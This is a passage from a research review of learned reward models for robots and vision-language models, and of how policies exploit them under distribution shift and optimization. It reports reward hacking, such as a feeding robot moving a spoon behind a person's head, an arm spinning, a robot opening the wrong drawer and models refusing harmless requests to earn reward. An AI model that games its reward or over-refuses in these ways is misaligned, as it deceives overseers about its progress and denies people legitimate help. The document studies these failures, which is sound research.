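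The evidence about positions is more direct. Rocamonde and colleagues list limited spatial reasoning among the known weaknesses behind their failures, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues had already seen CLIP fail on tasks that depended on where objects were. Li and colleagues tested CLIP with prompts that combined objects, counts, colors and positions, and it picked a correct image only about three percentage points more often than random choice. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from positions alone.

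Recent encoders such as SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2 may preserve more information about word order, but the reward is still a single cosine similarity, and no step checks whether the red block in the picture is the one on top. It is still unclear how much these encoders have reduced errors with word order and negation in robot scenes.

Models that process the words and the image together could make such a check, but as of 2026 they do so unreliably. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps a robot's recording fixed and changes only the description of the goal. A reliable model should give equivalent descriptions the same score, yet current models sometimes score the recording as a success under one description and a failure under another. Among models with similar average error, those with less consistent scores were also worse for choosing the best of several recordings.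 Models with greater general ability still had this problem.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* finds a related weakness with instructions that name a destination. When a robot dropped an object, general vision-language models predicted a setback much more often than they did overall. When it put the object in the wrong place, they predicted one only slightly more often than overall. Specialized models did better, but none detected more than half of these errors. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction.

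### A new body, new dynamics or a new goal

New textures, cameras and phrasing don't affect a Preference Transformer that receives only states and actions, but a change of robot can. Its input is a list of values, and training gives each position in the list a meaning that holds only for one robot.

The one-legged Hopper and two-legged Walker2d from the locomotion tests have state and action lists of different lengths, so a network built for one can't process the other's data. Two robot arms with seven joints each could cause a less obvious failure, because the fifth number in the state list might be an elbow angle for one arm and a wrist angle for the other. If the network has learned that a fifth number near 0.3 indicates a good grasp, it will still calculate a reward for the new arm, but that reward will be unrelated to grasping.

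The same action can have a different result under new dynamics. Suppose people compared clips of a robot walking on rubber and preferred long strides. On ice, the same stride from the same position may end in a fall. The learned reward for that step stays the same because it depends on the state, the action and the steps before it, none of which has changed yet. If the training comparisons included falls, later steps may earn a low reward, which would partly correct the error. But comparisons made on rubber don't establish how good a long stride is on ice, and this kind of partial identifiability can become harmful when an environment's rules change.

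The simplest change is a new goal. A reward model trained on clips of a robot heading for the north corner of a maze will keep rewarding movement north after the user moves the target south, unless the target's position is part of the model's input and varies during training.

The Bradley-Terry loss does not make scores reliable in any of these cases. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* points out that the scores are meaningful only for ranking items like those compared in training. The network will still output a score for an unfamiliar segment, and the score itself does not show whether it is reliable.

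CLIP should cope better than the Preference Transformer with new robot bodies, dynamics and goals. It scores camera images, which can show any robot and the result of an action under any dynamics, and a new goal needs only a new sentence. The policy still has to learn how to move the new body, and an unusual-looking robot raises the problem of unfamiliar images again. For both methods, the expected effects of new bodies and dynamics are inferred from how the rewards work and still need experimental tests.

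### How PEARL moves labels between tasks

PEARL, a method by Liu and colleagues, uses preference labels from an old task to produce labels for a new one. It then fits a new reward model to these labels instead of adapting the old reward function. It matches old recordings to new ones by comparing distances within each task. This avoids directly comparing states from different tasks, which may have different numbers of coordinates.

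Let $d_s(x_i,x_{i'})$ be the distance between two recordings of the old task and $d_t(y_j,y_{j'})$ the distance between two recordings of the new one. PEARL looks for matching weights $T_{ij}$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'})-d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}.$$

PEARL's experiments use four recordings from the old task, two of good behavior and two of poor or random behavior. PEARL sorts the new task's recordings into two clusters by similarity and draws a pair from each. Suppose the two good old recordings are 1 unit apart and the two random ones are 4 apart, while the new pairs are 2 and 5 units apart. If distances between good and bad recordings are the same in both tasks, matching the two closer pairs with each other gives squared differences that sum to $1^2+1^2=2$, and the opposite match gives $4^2+2^2=20$. PEARL picks the match with the smaller total, so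 it treats the new pair that is 2 units apart as good and labels comparisons accordingly.

The matching could also go wrong in this example. Good attempts may be close together because there are only a few ways to open a window, but a robot that always gets stuck in the same position also produces very similar recordings. The formula has no information about what success looks like in the new task, so it relies on good and bad behavior being arranged in roughly the same pattern as before.

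Across ten pairs of simulated robot-arm tasks, the transferred labels were 74.9% accurate on average, ranging from 63.2% to 87.0%. A Preference Transformer trained on these labels led to an average success rate of 71.2%. A version that also models the uncertainty of each reward reached 78.1%, compared with 83.8% for a Preference Transformer trained on correct labels for the new task.

These success rates probably make the labels look better than they are. On a lifting task, labels that were only 63.2% correct led to 74.4% success with the more robust version of Preference Transformer, while correct labels led to 68.8% with the original. Results varied by about 20 points between runs, so the difference may be chance, but the recordings evidently contained enough good behavior to compensate for many wrong labels. For the Meta-World tasks, the recordings came from earlier training runs that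 had used between 2,000 and 8,000 scripted labels for the new task, so a user who starts without labels would not have them.

Liu and colleagues found that transferred labels were less accurate when the tasks were less alike, with a correlation of −0.67 between label accuracy and one measure of the distance between tasks. They add that performance declines when the gap is large, as it is between the D4RL locomotion tasks, but give no figures. PEARL also requires both tasks to share the same actions, so it can transfer labels from closing a faucet to opening a window with the same arm, but it is not a general solution for a new body.

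### When color predicts the answer

Even on the same robot and task, a reward model can learn the wrong rule from comparisons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) study a robot that should pick up the larger of two cubes. If the larger cube is red in every comparison, "prefer the larger cube" and "prefer the red cube" fit all the answers equally well. When the larger cube is later blue, a reward model that learned to prefer red favors the wrong cube.

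Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". It has three ingredients. A trainable network turns a recording $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. A language model with fixed weights turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is the dot product $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$, much like an unscaled CLIP reward, and ReCouPLe splits the recording's vector into a part along the reason and a remainder:

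$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

It then fits the Bradley-Terry model using only the reward from $\phi_\parallel$, the part along the reason, so that this part has to explain the choice. The strict version also penalizes any difference in the remaining reward between the two recordings. A looser version allows that difference but trains the part along the reason to account for more of the choice.

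For example, suppose the vector for picking is $(1,1)$, the vector for placing is $(1,-1)$, and the vector for the reason is $(1,0)$. In the training data, the larger cube is red for picking and blue for placing. An ordinary model could encode every recording of a red cube as $(0,1)$ and of a blue cube as $(0,-1)$. Red then gets a reward of 1 for picking and blue gets −1, and the rewards are reversed for placing. The model predicts every comparison correctly without using size.

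Both encodings are zero along the reason's direction, so ReCouPLe's loss stays at the value that guessing would give. To reduce it, the network has to learn a feature that is higher in the preferred recording for both tasks. Size meets this condition, but redness doesn't, because the preferred cube is blue in the placing task.

This separation depends on the tasks having opposite colors. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could encode redness along the direction for "the cube is larger", since the formulas don't specify what "larger" looks like. A reason helps to separate a cause from a coincidence when the data includes cases where one occurs without the other and the same reason applies to all of those cases. Even then, a network might identify the task from the scene and learn a separate color rule for each one.

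Hwang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with cubes: picking, pushing, placing and pulling. With the original colors, most models predicted nearly all held-out comparisons correctly. The researchers then swapped the colors. In a separate test with two pushing tasks, they used floor color as the misleading clue and swapped it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons predicted correctly after the swap, with the cube results averaged over the four tasks.

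| Reward model | Cubes, from states | Cubes, from images | Floor, pushing | Floor, pushing past a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 80.6 | 32.3 | 23.3 | 11.3 |
| Comparisons, all tasks together | 86.4 | 70.5 | 36.7 | 22.7 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 87.8 | 98.5 | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 81.9 | 98.5 | 79.3 | 90.0 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the models with the lowest figures had learned to rely on the color and did so consistently. In the pulling task with images, the accuracy of a model trained only on that task fell from 100% to 5.3% after the color swap. Held-out comparisons with the original colors did not reveal the problem. Such a shortcut can lead to reward misidentification, in which a reward does well on held-out comparisons but leads to bad behavior when a policy optimizes it.

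Training on several tasks already removed part of the problem because the colors differed between tasks. With states as input, it removed nearly as much of the problem as the strict version of ReCouPLe did. The states listed each cube's size as a number, which probably made size easier to find. Reasons made a much larger difference with images. A simpler method that used the same reasons as an additional score to predict reached 88.9% on the cubes with images as input, so the projection added about ten points beyond the information in the reasons.

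Adding comparisons helped more when they came with reasons. With two tasks and states as input, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy on picking from 57.3% to 69.3% for the model without reasons and from 73.3% to 91.3% for the strict version. With 1,000 comparisons, accuracy was still 78.3% when only a quarter had reasons, compared with 82.0% when all did. Using sixteen phrasings of the reason, including negations such as "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy to 86.7%.

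The researchers also tested a new task, moving an object without a wall, after training on pushing, pushing past a wall, and moving an object over a wall. ReCouPLe correctly predicted 66.3% of comparisons in the strict version and 62.7% in the looser one, compared with 54.7% without reasons. Both versions did better than guessing but were still far from reliable.

Programs rather than people generated all of these comparisons and reasons. In the cube tasks, a program always preferred the larger cube and gave its size as the reason. In the other tasks, a program drew the reason at random, favoring whatever had contributed most to the preferred recording's score. Real people may leave out the decisive detail or give a reason that sounds good but didn't drive their choice. All the tests took place in simulation, and none used a Preference Transformer. A transformer trained on the same comparisons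 would face the same ambiguity, because color and size explain them equally well.

### Comparing both lines under the same shift

A brief search found no study that tests a CLIP reward and a reward learned from comparisons under the same shift. Two papers come close. *VLP* (2025) compares CLIP rewards with a vision-language model trained to predict preferences, and tests that model on five unseen tasks. The preference model's labels agree better with scripted labels than CLIP-style rewards agree with the true reward, but the two correlations involve different kinds of quantities. *CoRe* (2026) runs a CLIP score and several preference-based methods on the same manipulation tasks. To make the comparison fair, it makes the robot arm transparent and points the camera at the objects, which removes some of the differences in body and viewpoint that a test of input shift would need.

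The cube experiment would be a good place to start. Its image-based models already use camera images, so researchers could have CLIP score the same recordings against a sentence about lifting the larger cube. CLIP could not have learned the color shortcut from those comparisons, but it would have to judge relative size, which may be difficult for it. Until someone runs such a test, the two lines of work can only be compared across separate experiments, and the percentages in different columns below measure different things.

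| Shift | CLIP reward | Comparisons only | Comparisons with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Measured: 36% kneeling success with original textures, 91% with realistic ones | Measured: 81% accuracy after color swaps with states, 32% with images | Measured: 88% with states and 99% with images (strict version) |
| Viewpoint | Measured: 91% kneeling success before moving the camera, 100% after; unstable scores when the view keeps switching | Predicted: no effect with states, errors with images | Predicted: no effect with states, errors with images |
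| Wording | Measured: descriptive prompts trained better phone agents than orders. Predicted: errors with negation | Predicted: no effect on a model without text input | Measured: varied reasons during training helped the strict version. Predicted: some sensitivity to new task descriptions |
| Body | Predicted: usable if the robot resembles something in CLIP's training images | Predicted: failure with states, because the numbers change meaning | Predicted: failure with states |
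| Dynamics | Predicted: still valid if the image shows the result | Predicted: rewards for actions that no longer work | Predicted: rewards for actions that no longer work |
| Task | Measured: 100% success on five of eight poses, 0% on two | Measured: 55% accuracy on a new task; labels transferred by PEARL were 75% correct | Measured: 63% to 66% accuracy on the same new task |

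## What happens when an agent optimizes the reward

In the cube experiment, the researchers caused the shift by swapping the colors. In optimization-induced shift, the agent's policy moves away from the training data as the agent pursues high scores, even if the scene, robot and task stay the same.

### From a small average error to a large one

Let $e(s,a)=|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|$ be the gap between the learned and the true reward for action $a$ in state $s$. A held-out test estimates the average gap under $D$, the distribution of the training data. A policy $\pi$ visits the same states and actions with different frequencies, $d_\pi$. If it visits none of them more than $C$ times as often as the data does, then

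$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[e]=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a)\;\le\;C\sum_{s,a}D(s,a)\,e(s,a)=C\,\mathbb{E}_D[e].$$

Suppose the reward model is right on 99% of its data and off by 1 on the other 1%, so its average error is 0.01. A policy that stays in the badly scored states visits them 100 times as often as they appear in the data, so $C$ is 100 and the average error rises to $100\times0.01=1$. A policy that visited them only twice as often would have an average error of 0.02. If a policy visits a state that is missing from the data, no finite $C$ exists, and the held-out error does not bound the policy's error.

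The harm an error does depends on its direction, because optimization moves the policy toward states whose reward the model overestimates and away from those it underestimates. Suppose the true reward is 0.9 in ordinary states and 0 in rare ones, where the model predicts 1. The policy goes to the rare states and loses 0.9 per step. If the rare states are really worth 1 and the model predicts 0, the policy avoids them and loses only 0.1 per step.

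This loss compared with the best possible policy is the trained policy's regret. A policy that maximizes the learned reward scores at least as high on it as the best policy does. It can therefore fall short on the true reward only if the model overrates the trained policy or underrates the best one, so the average regret per step is at most

$$(C_{\text{trained}}+C_{\text{best}})\;\mathbb{E}_D[e].$$

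If every state-action pair makes up at least 0.1% of the data, both factors are at most 1,000. Guaranteeing average regret below 0.1 would then require an average error below 0.00005. A low enough error guarantees a good policy under these conditions, but the rarer the rarest state-action pair is in the data, the lower the error must be.

*CriticHack* cites Fluri and colleagues' *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) for the general result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Under the bound, such a failure requires that the data contain little of some behavior, that the reward model overrate it, and that the policy be able to reach it and keep doing it.

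A reward model fitted to comparisons has an even weaker guarantee. It is usually tested on how often it ranks two segments correctly, which doesn't show how large its errors are.

### High accuracy and failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested how far such a reward can mislead a policy in three simulated tasks with a known true reward. In Reacher, a jointed arm reaches for a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

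A program created recordings of varying quality by replacing some of an expert policy's actions with random ones, then labeled pairs of recordings using the true reward. A small feed-forward network learned a reward from 52,326 of these synthetic comparisons per task, and a policy then trained on that reward for a million steps. The success rates are averages over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
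|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies failed because they learned to maximize the wrong reward, not because they had too little training. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged a total of 277 under that reward, compared with 124 for the policy trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, their averages were −27 and 129, respectively.

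The data was probably also less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. Comparing each of 324 recordings with every other gives exactly 52,326 pairs, so the program may well have used only 324 recordings.

The feeding robot shows that a reward can be correct on nearly all the data and still favor the wrong behavior. Along a line through the mouth, the spoon's position is positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The robot should reduce the absolute distance to the mouth, but the network learned to reduce the signed distance.

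| Spoon position | Minus absolute distance | Minus signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The two formulas agree everywhere in front of the face, and most of the recordings approach the mouth from there. The policy then learned to move the spoon toward and even past the head, because it received more reward for this than for feeding the person. More recordings of the same kind would have fitted both formulas equally well.

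In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The network had correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of a successful reach. But high speed correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected comparisons between the recordings, where speeds were moderate. The policy could spin the arm much faster than in any recording, fast enough for the speed term to outweigh everything else. The itch-scratching robot also turned the last part of its arm in a circle, because the network had put too much weight on the commands for two joints.

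Tien and colleagues also measured the shift directly, using KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. They compared the states and actions in the recordings with those the policy visited. Irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds made the difference much larger. Removing them greatly improved performance on Reacher but didn't help with feeding, because there the network had misused a relevant input, the spoon's distance from the mouth.

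Noisy labels gave further evidence of a shift. When the researchers measured EPIC distance on the recordings, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect labels. They were farther from it on the states that the policies visited. A test on the recordings would therefore have ranked the worse reward higher.

Another failure occurred when the reward model couldn't observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 4%. A policy with the same limited view reached 99% when it trained on the true reward. Judging a behavior can therefore require more information than performing it.

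These 2022 results show that an agent can fail almost completely even when its reward model was trained on tens of thousands of labels and is over 90% accurate on new comparisons. The experiments used a small network, labels generated by a program, and comparisons collected before policy training began, so they do not show how often a Preference Transformer would fail.

### When the training reward is correct

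An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should collect a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the agent may learn only to run to the right. When someone moves the coin, the agent runs past it.

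The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout and would give the agent nothing for running past the coin, whereas the reward in the feeding task gives the robot a high score for moving the spoon behind the head. Scoring the bad behavior with the training reward is therefore a simple way to tell the two failures apart. A low score suggests goal misgeneralization, and a high score means the reward itself is wrong. A better reward model fixes only the second failure.

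Both failures can come from the same kind of coincidence in the data. Chen and colleagues built small grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is as good a sign of success as being at the goal. A reward model that relies on the water will reward the agent for stopping anywhere.

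The same method learned the right reward in some runs and the wrong one in others. In a version with deadly lava squares, ordinary preference learning earned an average true return of 8.7 over five runs, with a spread of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the difference between methods to how many of the five runs learned the false clue. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a set of comparisons identifies the right reward.

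### False positives and false negatives

Overestimated rewards can harm learning when the reward indicates only whether a task is complete. In a small experiment in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a simulated arm to reach a position and randomly changed some of its rewards. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply when failures began to earn rewards.

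False positives do more harm than false negatives, partly because failures are far more common early in training. If a robot arm reaches the target in 1 step out of 100, a false positive rate of 10% produces about ten undeserved rewards for every deserved one. A false negative rate of 10% only removes a tenth of the deserved rewards.

Random errors in a reward do less harm than consistent ones. If every failure is equally likely to be rewarded, reaching the target remains the best behavior, though the agent takes longer to discover it. A learned reward, however, tends to be wrong in the same way whenever a situation recurs. The agent can return to that situation and collect the reward repeatedly, which makes the wrong behavior the best one under that reward. Lin and colleagues warned in 2019 that agents could exploit such errors in pretrained image representations.

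Similarity rewards make many consistent mistakes of this kind. In 2024, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and X-CLIP, a similar model for video, on recordings of experts playing three games. They then altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that the recording no longer fulfilled the instruction. They played recordings backward, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two subtasks, or removed one. The models still gave the altered pairs high similarity scores.

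Huang and colleagues then trained agents with these scores as an extra reward, to supplement the games' own reward, which agents receive only when they reach a goal. These agents often did worse than agents given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, even though that bonus contains no information about the instructions. A map of the similarity rewards showed that agents collected many of them away from the states that completed the instruction.

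The comparison suggests that a detailed but misleading reward can be worse than a general incentive to explore. The similarity may still have contained useful information, since the researchers chose a strong exploration method and deliberately difficult games. Baumli and colleagues saw true reward rise along with a CLIP reward in their simpler house and phone tasks.

### Rising reward without success

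Newer vision-language models can still reward an unfinished task. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, asked one whether a simulated robot had completed a nut-assembly task. The model's output was often yes before the robot had finished, for instance while it was still picking up the nut. When the researchers trained an agent on these outputs over five runs, the predicted reward rose, but the agent never completed the task.

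This June 2026 example shows why a rising reward curve is poor evidence of progress. Without the simulator's true reward, the curve would have looked like successful training. The researchers use the example to motivate their own method, so it doesn't indicate how common such complete failures are.

Optimizing a learned reward can raise the success rate while making one kind of failure more common. The drawer policies in *CriticHack* had to open the middle drawer. Training on Robometer's success probability raised their success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. But the share of attempts that failed the task and opened the upper drawer further also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's true signal raised success by 13.9 points and changed these wrong-object failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

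The researchers repeated the comparison on a real robot arm, using policies trained in simulation. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the true signal. Success rose to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true signal.

The usual accuracy test missed this because most failures were easy to recognize. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher with probability 0.85. That probability was only 0.54 when the failure involved the wrong drawer, but above 0.9 for all other failures, which made up more than four fifths of the failures in the test.

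*CriticHack* also explains why both outcomes grow together. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$, where the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The best policy then produces each possible attempt $\tau$ with a probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts the policy could replace with it, even if another outcome scores higher. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18.

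A rough calculation treats every attempt in a group as having the group's average reward. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula changes the shares as follows:

| Outcome | Initial share | Share after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 47% |

Training replaces obvious failures with both successes and mistakes that look like success. If wrong-object failures had the highest individual scores, stronger optimization would eventually replace successes with these failures.

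The researchers used this rule to predict results on another task, in which a robot had to stack one of two cubes. They expected Robometer to increase wrong-cube stacks in only one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. Because the researchers made these predictions before training, they are much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to the results afterwards.

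### Reward hacking in models that answer questions

Reward hacking also occurs when the agent answers questions about images. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to decide whether to answer a question or refuse it as unsafe. "Multimodal" here refers to the input media. They computed the rewards with rules and automatic checks, and used a much larger vision-language model to evaluate the results.

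The simplest reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favored refusals. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on it hacked the reward in 42.6% of its answers to clear questions and 48.1% to ambiguous ones. Many of these answers were refusals of harmless requests. A 32-billion-parameter model hacked the reward in 18.3% of its answers to clear questions, but 54.9% of its answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

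A reward that also compared answers with a reference answer lowered the smaller model's rate on clear questions to 25.5%. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised the rate slightly, to 27.7%. The model could satisfy this check by mentioning objects, whether or not they were in the picture. In a separate chart-reading test, a reward for correct formatting rose to 4.7 times its initial level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

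Yao and colleagues also measured the hacking rate among only the answers whose reward had increased during training. In several settings, it was higher than the rate among all answers. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure doesn't show whether the earlier answer was already a hack, but the overall decline in judged quality under the simplest reward supports their conclusion.

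These July 2026 results are relevant because the models found different exploits for different rewards, although none of the rewards was based on CLIP or learned from people's comparisons. The judge may also have made mistakes. Knowing which easy behaviors a reward scores the same as success helps predict what an agent will do.

### Does held-out accuracy predict a good policy?

Lee and colleagues found a much closer link between accuracy and success than Tien and colleagues. Before building RoboReward, they trained reward models on three simulated robot-arm tasks and saved them at different stages of training. They measured each saved model's average error on held-out recordings, then trained policies on its scores. Accuracy correlated with policy success at 0.83, so they recommend held-out accuracy as an effective signal of how well a reward will work.

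The disagreement may be partly due to how much the policies could change. Lee and colleagues started with a diffusion policy, a network trained on demonstrations to turn random noise into robot movements. They improved it with DSRL, which chooses better noise but leaves the network fixed, so the robot can only do what the pretrained policy could already produce. Tien and colleagues gave their policies a million steps to find any behavior that scored well, and the policies found movements that were missing from the recordings. The bound's $C$ was therefore probably much smaller for Lee and colleagues.

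This explanation is an inference, because Lee and colleagues do not report how far their policies moved. If it is correct, the same reward models should look more reliable under an optimizer that moves the policy less. Two studies of language models allow a partial test.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of reversed labels. Each model in turn served as the "true" reward for the other nine. The researchers optimized a policy against one of the other models and measured its improvement on the "true" reward, as a share of the improvement from optimizing the "true" reward directly. With best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and picks the highest-scoring one, this share had a correlation of 0.75 with the reward model's accuracy. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and no penalty for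 moving away from the initial policy, the correlation was 0.64.

Best-of-n cannot produce an answer outside the language model's existing range, so the difference fits the explanation. Wen and colleagues also found that testing the reward model on pairs of average and poor answers was most informative for best-of-n, while pairs of excellent and average answers were informative for PPO. The PPO policy spent more time in that higher range.

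The second test comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for language reward models. One group of nine strong reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n results is about 0.71, while the correlation with PPO results is about −0.26. This also fits the explanation, but much of the best-of-n correlation depends on a single weak model. The PPO results all lay within 1.2 points of each other, so their correlation may be mostly noise.

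*CriticHack* provides evidence that distance from the initial policy doesn't fully explain why failures increase. In one experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, much as DSRL changes only the noise. Wrong-object failures still increased in 11 of 20 training runs. In the main drawer experiments, policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the initial policy, by KL divergence, as policies trained on rewards that didn't increase these failures. Within a Robometer run, failures did grow with distance. So moving further makes a bad reward more harmful, but distance alone doesn't show whether the reward is bad.

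The range of accuracy is at least as good an explanation for the high correlation. Lee and colleagues included a model without any reward training and models from several later stages. Almost any sensible measure would separate an untrained model from a finished one. Tien and colleagues mostly compared models that were already very accurate, and one with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5%. Wen and colleagues also found quite different policy results for reward models of similar accuracy.

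The studies also measured different things. Lee and colleagues used the average distance between predicted and true progress scores, which counts a large mistake more than a small one, while Tien and colleagues used the share of pairs ranked correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still make learning arbitrarily slow. For example, rewards of 1 and 0 rank two behaviors the same way as rewards of 0.501 and 0.500, but the second pair gives the agent a much weaker training signal. A less accurate reward model with larger differences between rewards can therefore produce a better policy in the same training time.

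This evidence supports using held-out accuracy to reject poor reward models, but not to choose between good ones or to approve one for long training. Average scores are especially unsuitable for approving a model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a survey, cites work in which pessimistic evaluations predicted policy results better than average scores did. The bound suggests this is because a policy can spend all its time in the situations where the reward model does worst. One could test the distance explanation directly by training policies on the same reward models with both DSRL and an unrestricted algorithm, and recording how far each policy moved.

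### The failures to expect from each method

None of these experiments compares agents trained on a CLIP reward with agents trained on a Preference Transformer reward, so the following expectations are inferences from how the rewards work and how similar models have failed.

An agent with a CLIP reward is likely to learn behavior that looks right in a single frame. It may hold a hand in front of an object without grasping it, or manipulate a different object that matches most of the words in the task description. It may also stop partway, at a point that resembles the goal, especially if the next step would temporarily lower the similarity. CLIP's weights stay fixed during training, so a successful trick keeps earning reward until someone changes the description, the camera or the model.

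Extreme speeds should be less of a problem for a CLIP-based reward, because one frame shows little about speed and cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, however extreme the behavior. A robot also has less control over its reward model's input than an image generator does, because it can change the picture only by moving itself and the objects around it. An image generator can change every pixel, and one trained on a CLIP-based score produced garish pictures.

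A Preference Transformer that receives states and actions should be more vulnerable to unusual movements. Like the network that rewarded spinning, it can learn a small false weight on a speed or joint angle and apply it far outside the range of its data. Unless its designer limits the output, the reward can keep growing with the movement. Its use of history may add another weakness, because a window of 100 steps allows many more combinations than a single step, and comparisons cover only a tiny share of them. The policy could find a strange sequence of ordinary movements that scores highly.

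The published benchmark results for the Preference Transformer provide little evidence about this risk, because most come from offline training, which keeps the policy close to the recordings and so keeps $C$ small. The double backflip used online training, but the researchers supplied new comparisons in each round. Long online training on a fixed Preference Transformer would be a better test.

Models such as Robometer should fail mainly by rewarding actions that look like progress on the task but involve the wrong object or place. *CriticHack* confirms this for the drawer and for one arrangement of the cubes. Such models were trained on enough robot behavior to give low scores to a robot that does nothing useful, so an agent can score higher by competently doing the wrong thing.

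The failures also differ in how easily a person would notice them. Anyone who watches the Reacher arm spin can tell that something has gone wrong. A robot that smoothly opens the wrong drawer looks successful unless the viewer checks which drawer it was supposed to open.

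## Whether scale, data or fresh feedback repairs the failures

Researchers disagree about how to repair these failures, and about whether a complete repair exists.

Some researchers expect larger pretrained models to remove most of these failures. Rocamonde and colleagues took this position in 2023, when they blamed the failed arm poses on the CLIP models of the time. If they are right, robot owners mostly have to wait for larger models.

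Others think training data matters more than model size. In RoboReward, Lee and colleagues concluded that a general reward model has to train on failures from many robots and scenes. A model trained only on successful demonstrations, whatever its size, has had little chance to learn what a failed attempt looks like.

Still others expect a gap between the learned and the true reward to remain whatever developers do. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate the problems that better methods could solve from those inherent in the approach. They want developers to add other safeguards and outside audits. Wang and colleagues go further in their 2026 survey of reward hacking, calling it "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". They argue that a reward model compresses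 many human criteria into one number, so some bad behavior gets the same score as good behavior, and a policy optimized hard enough will find it.

### What a larger reward model changes

Measuring this gap with human judges would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices. Then they optimized a language model against each one. To measure how far the language model had moved, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the initial policy. The true score followed

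$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial rise and $\beta$ the later decline, with separate values for each method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the model grew. The effect is easiest to see with made-up values. If $\alpha$ is 1, the formula gives:

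| | Smaller reward model, β = 0.5 | Larger reward model, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest true score | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at that point | 7.4 | 20 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 55 | 148 |

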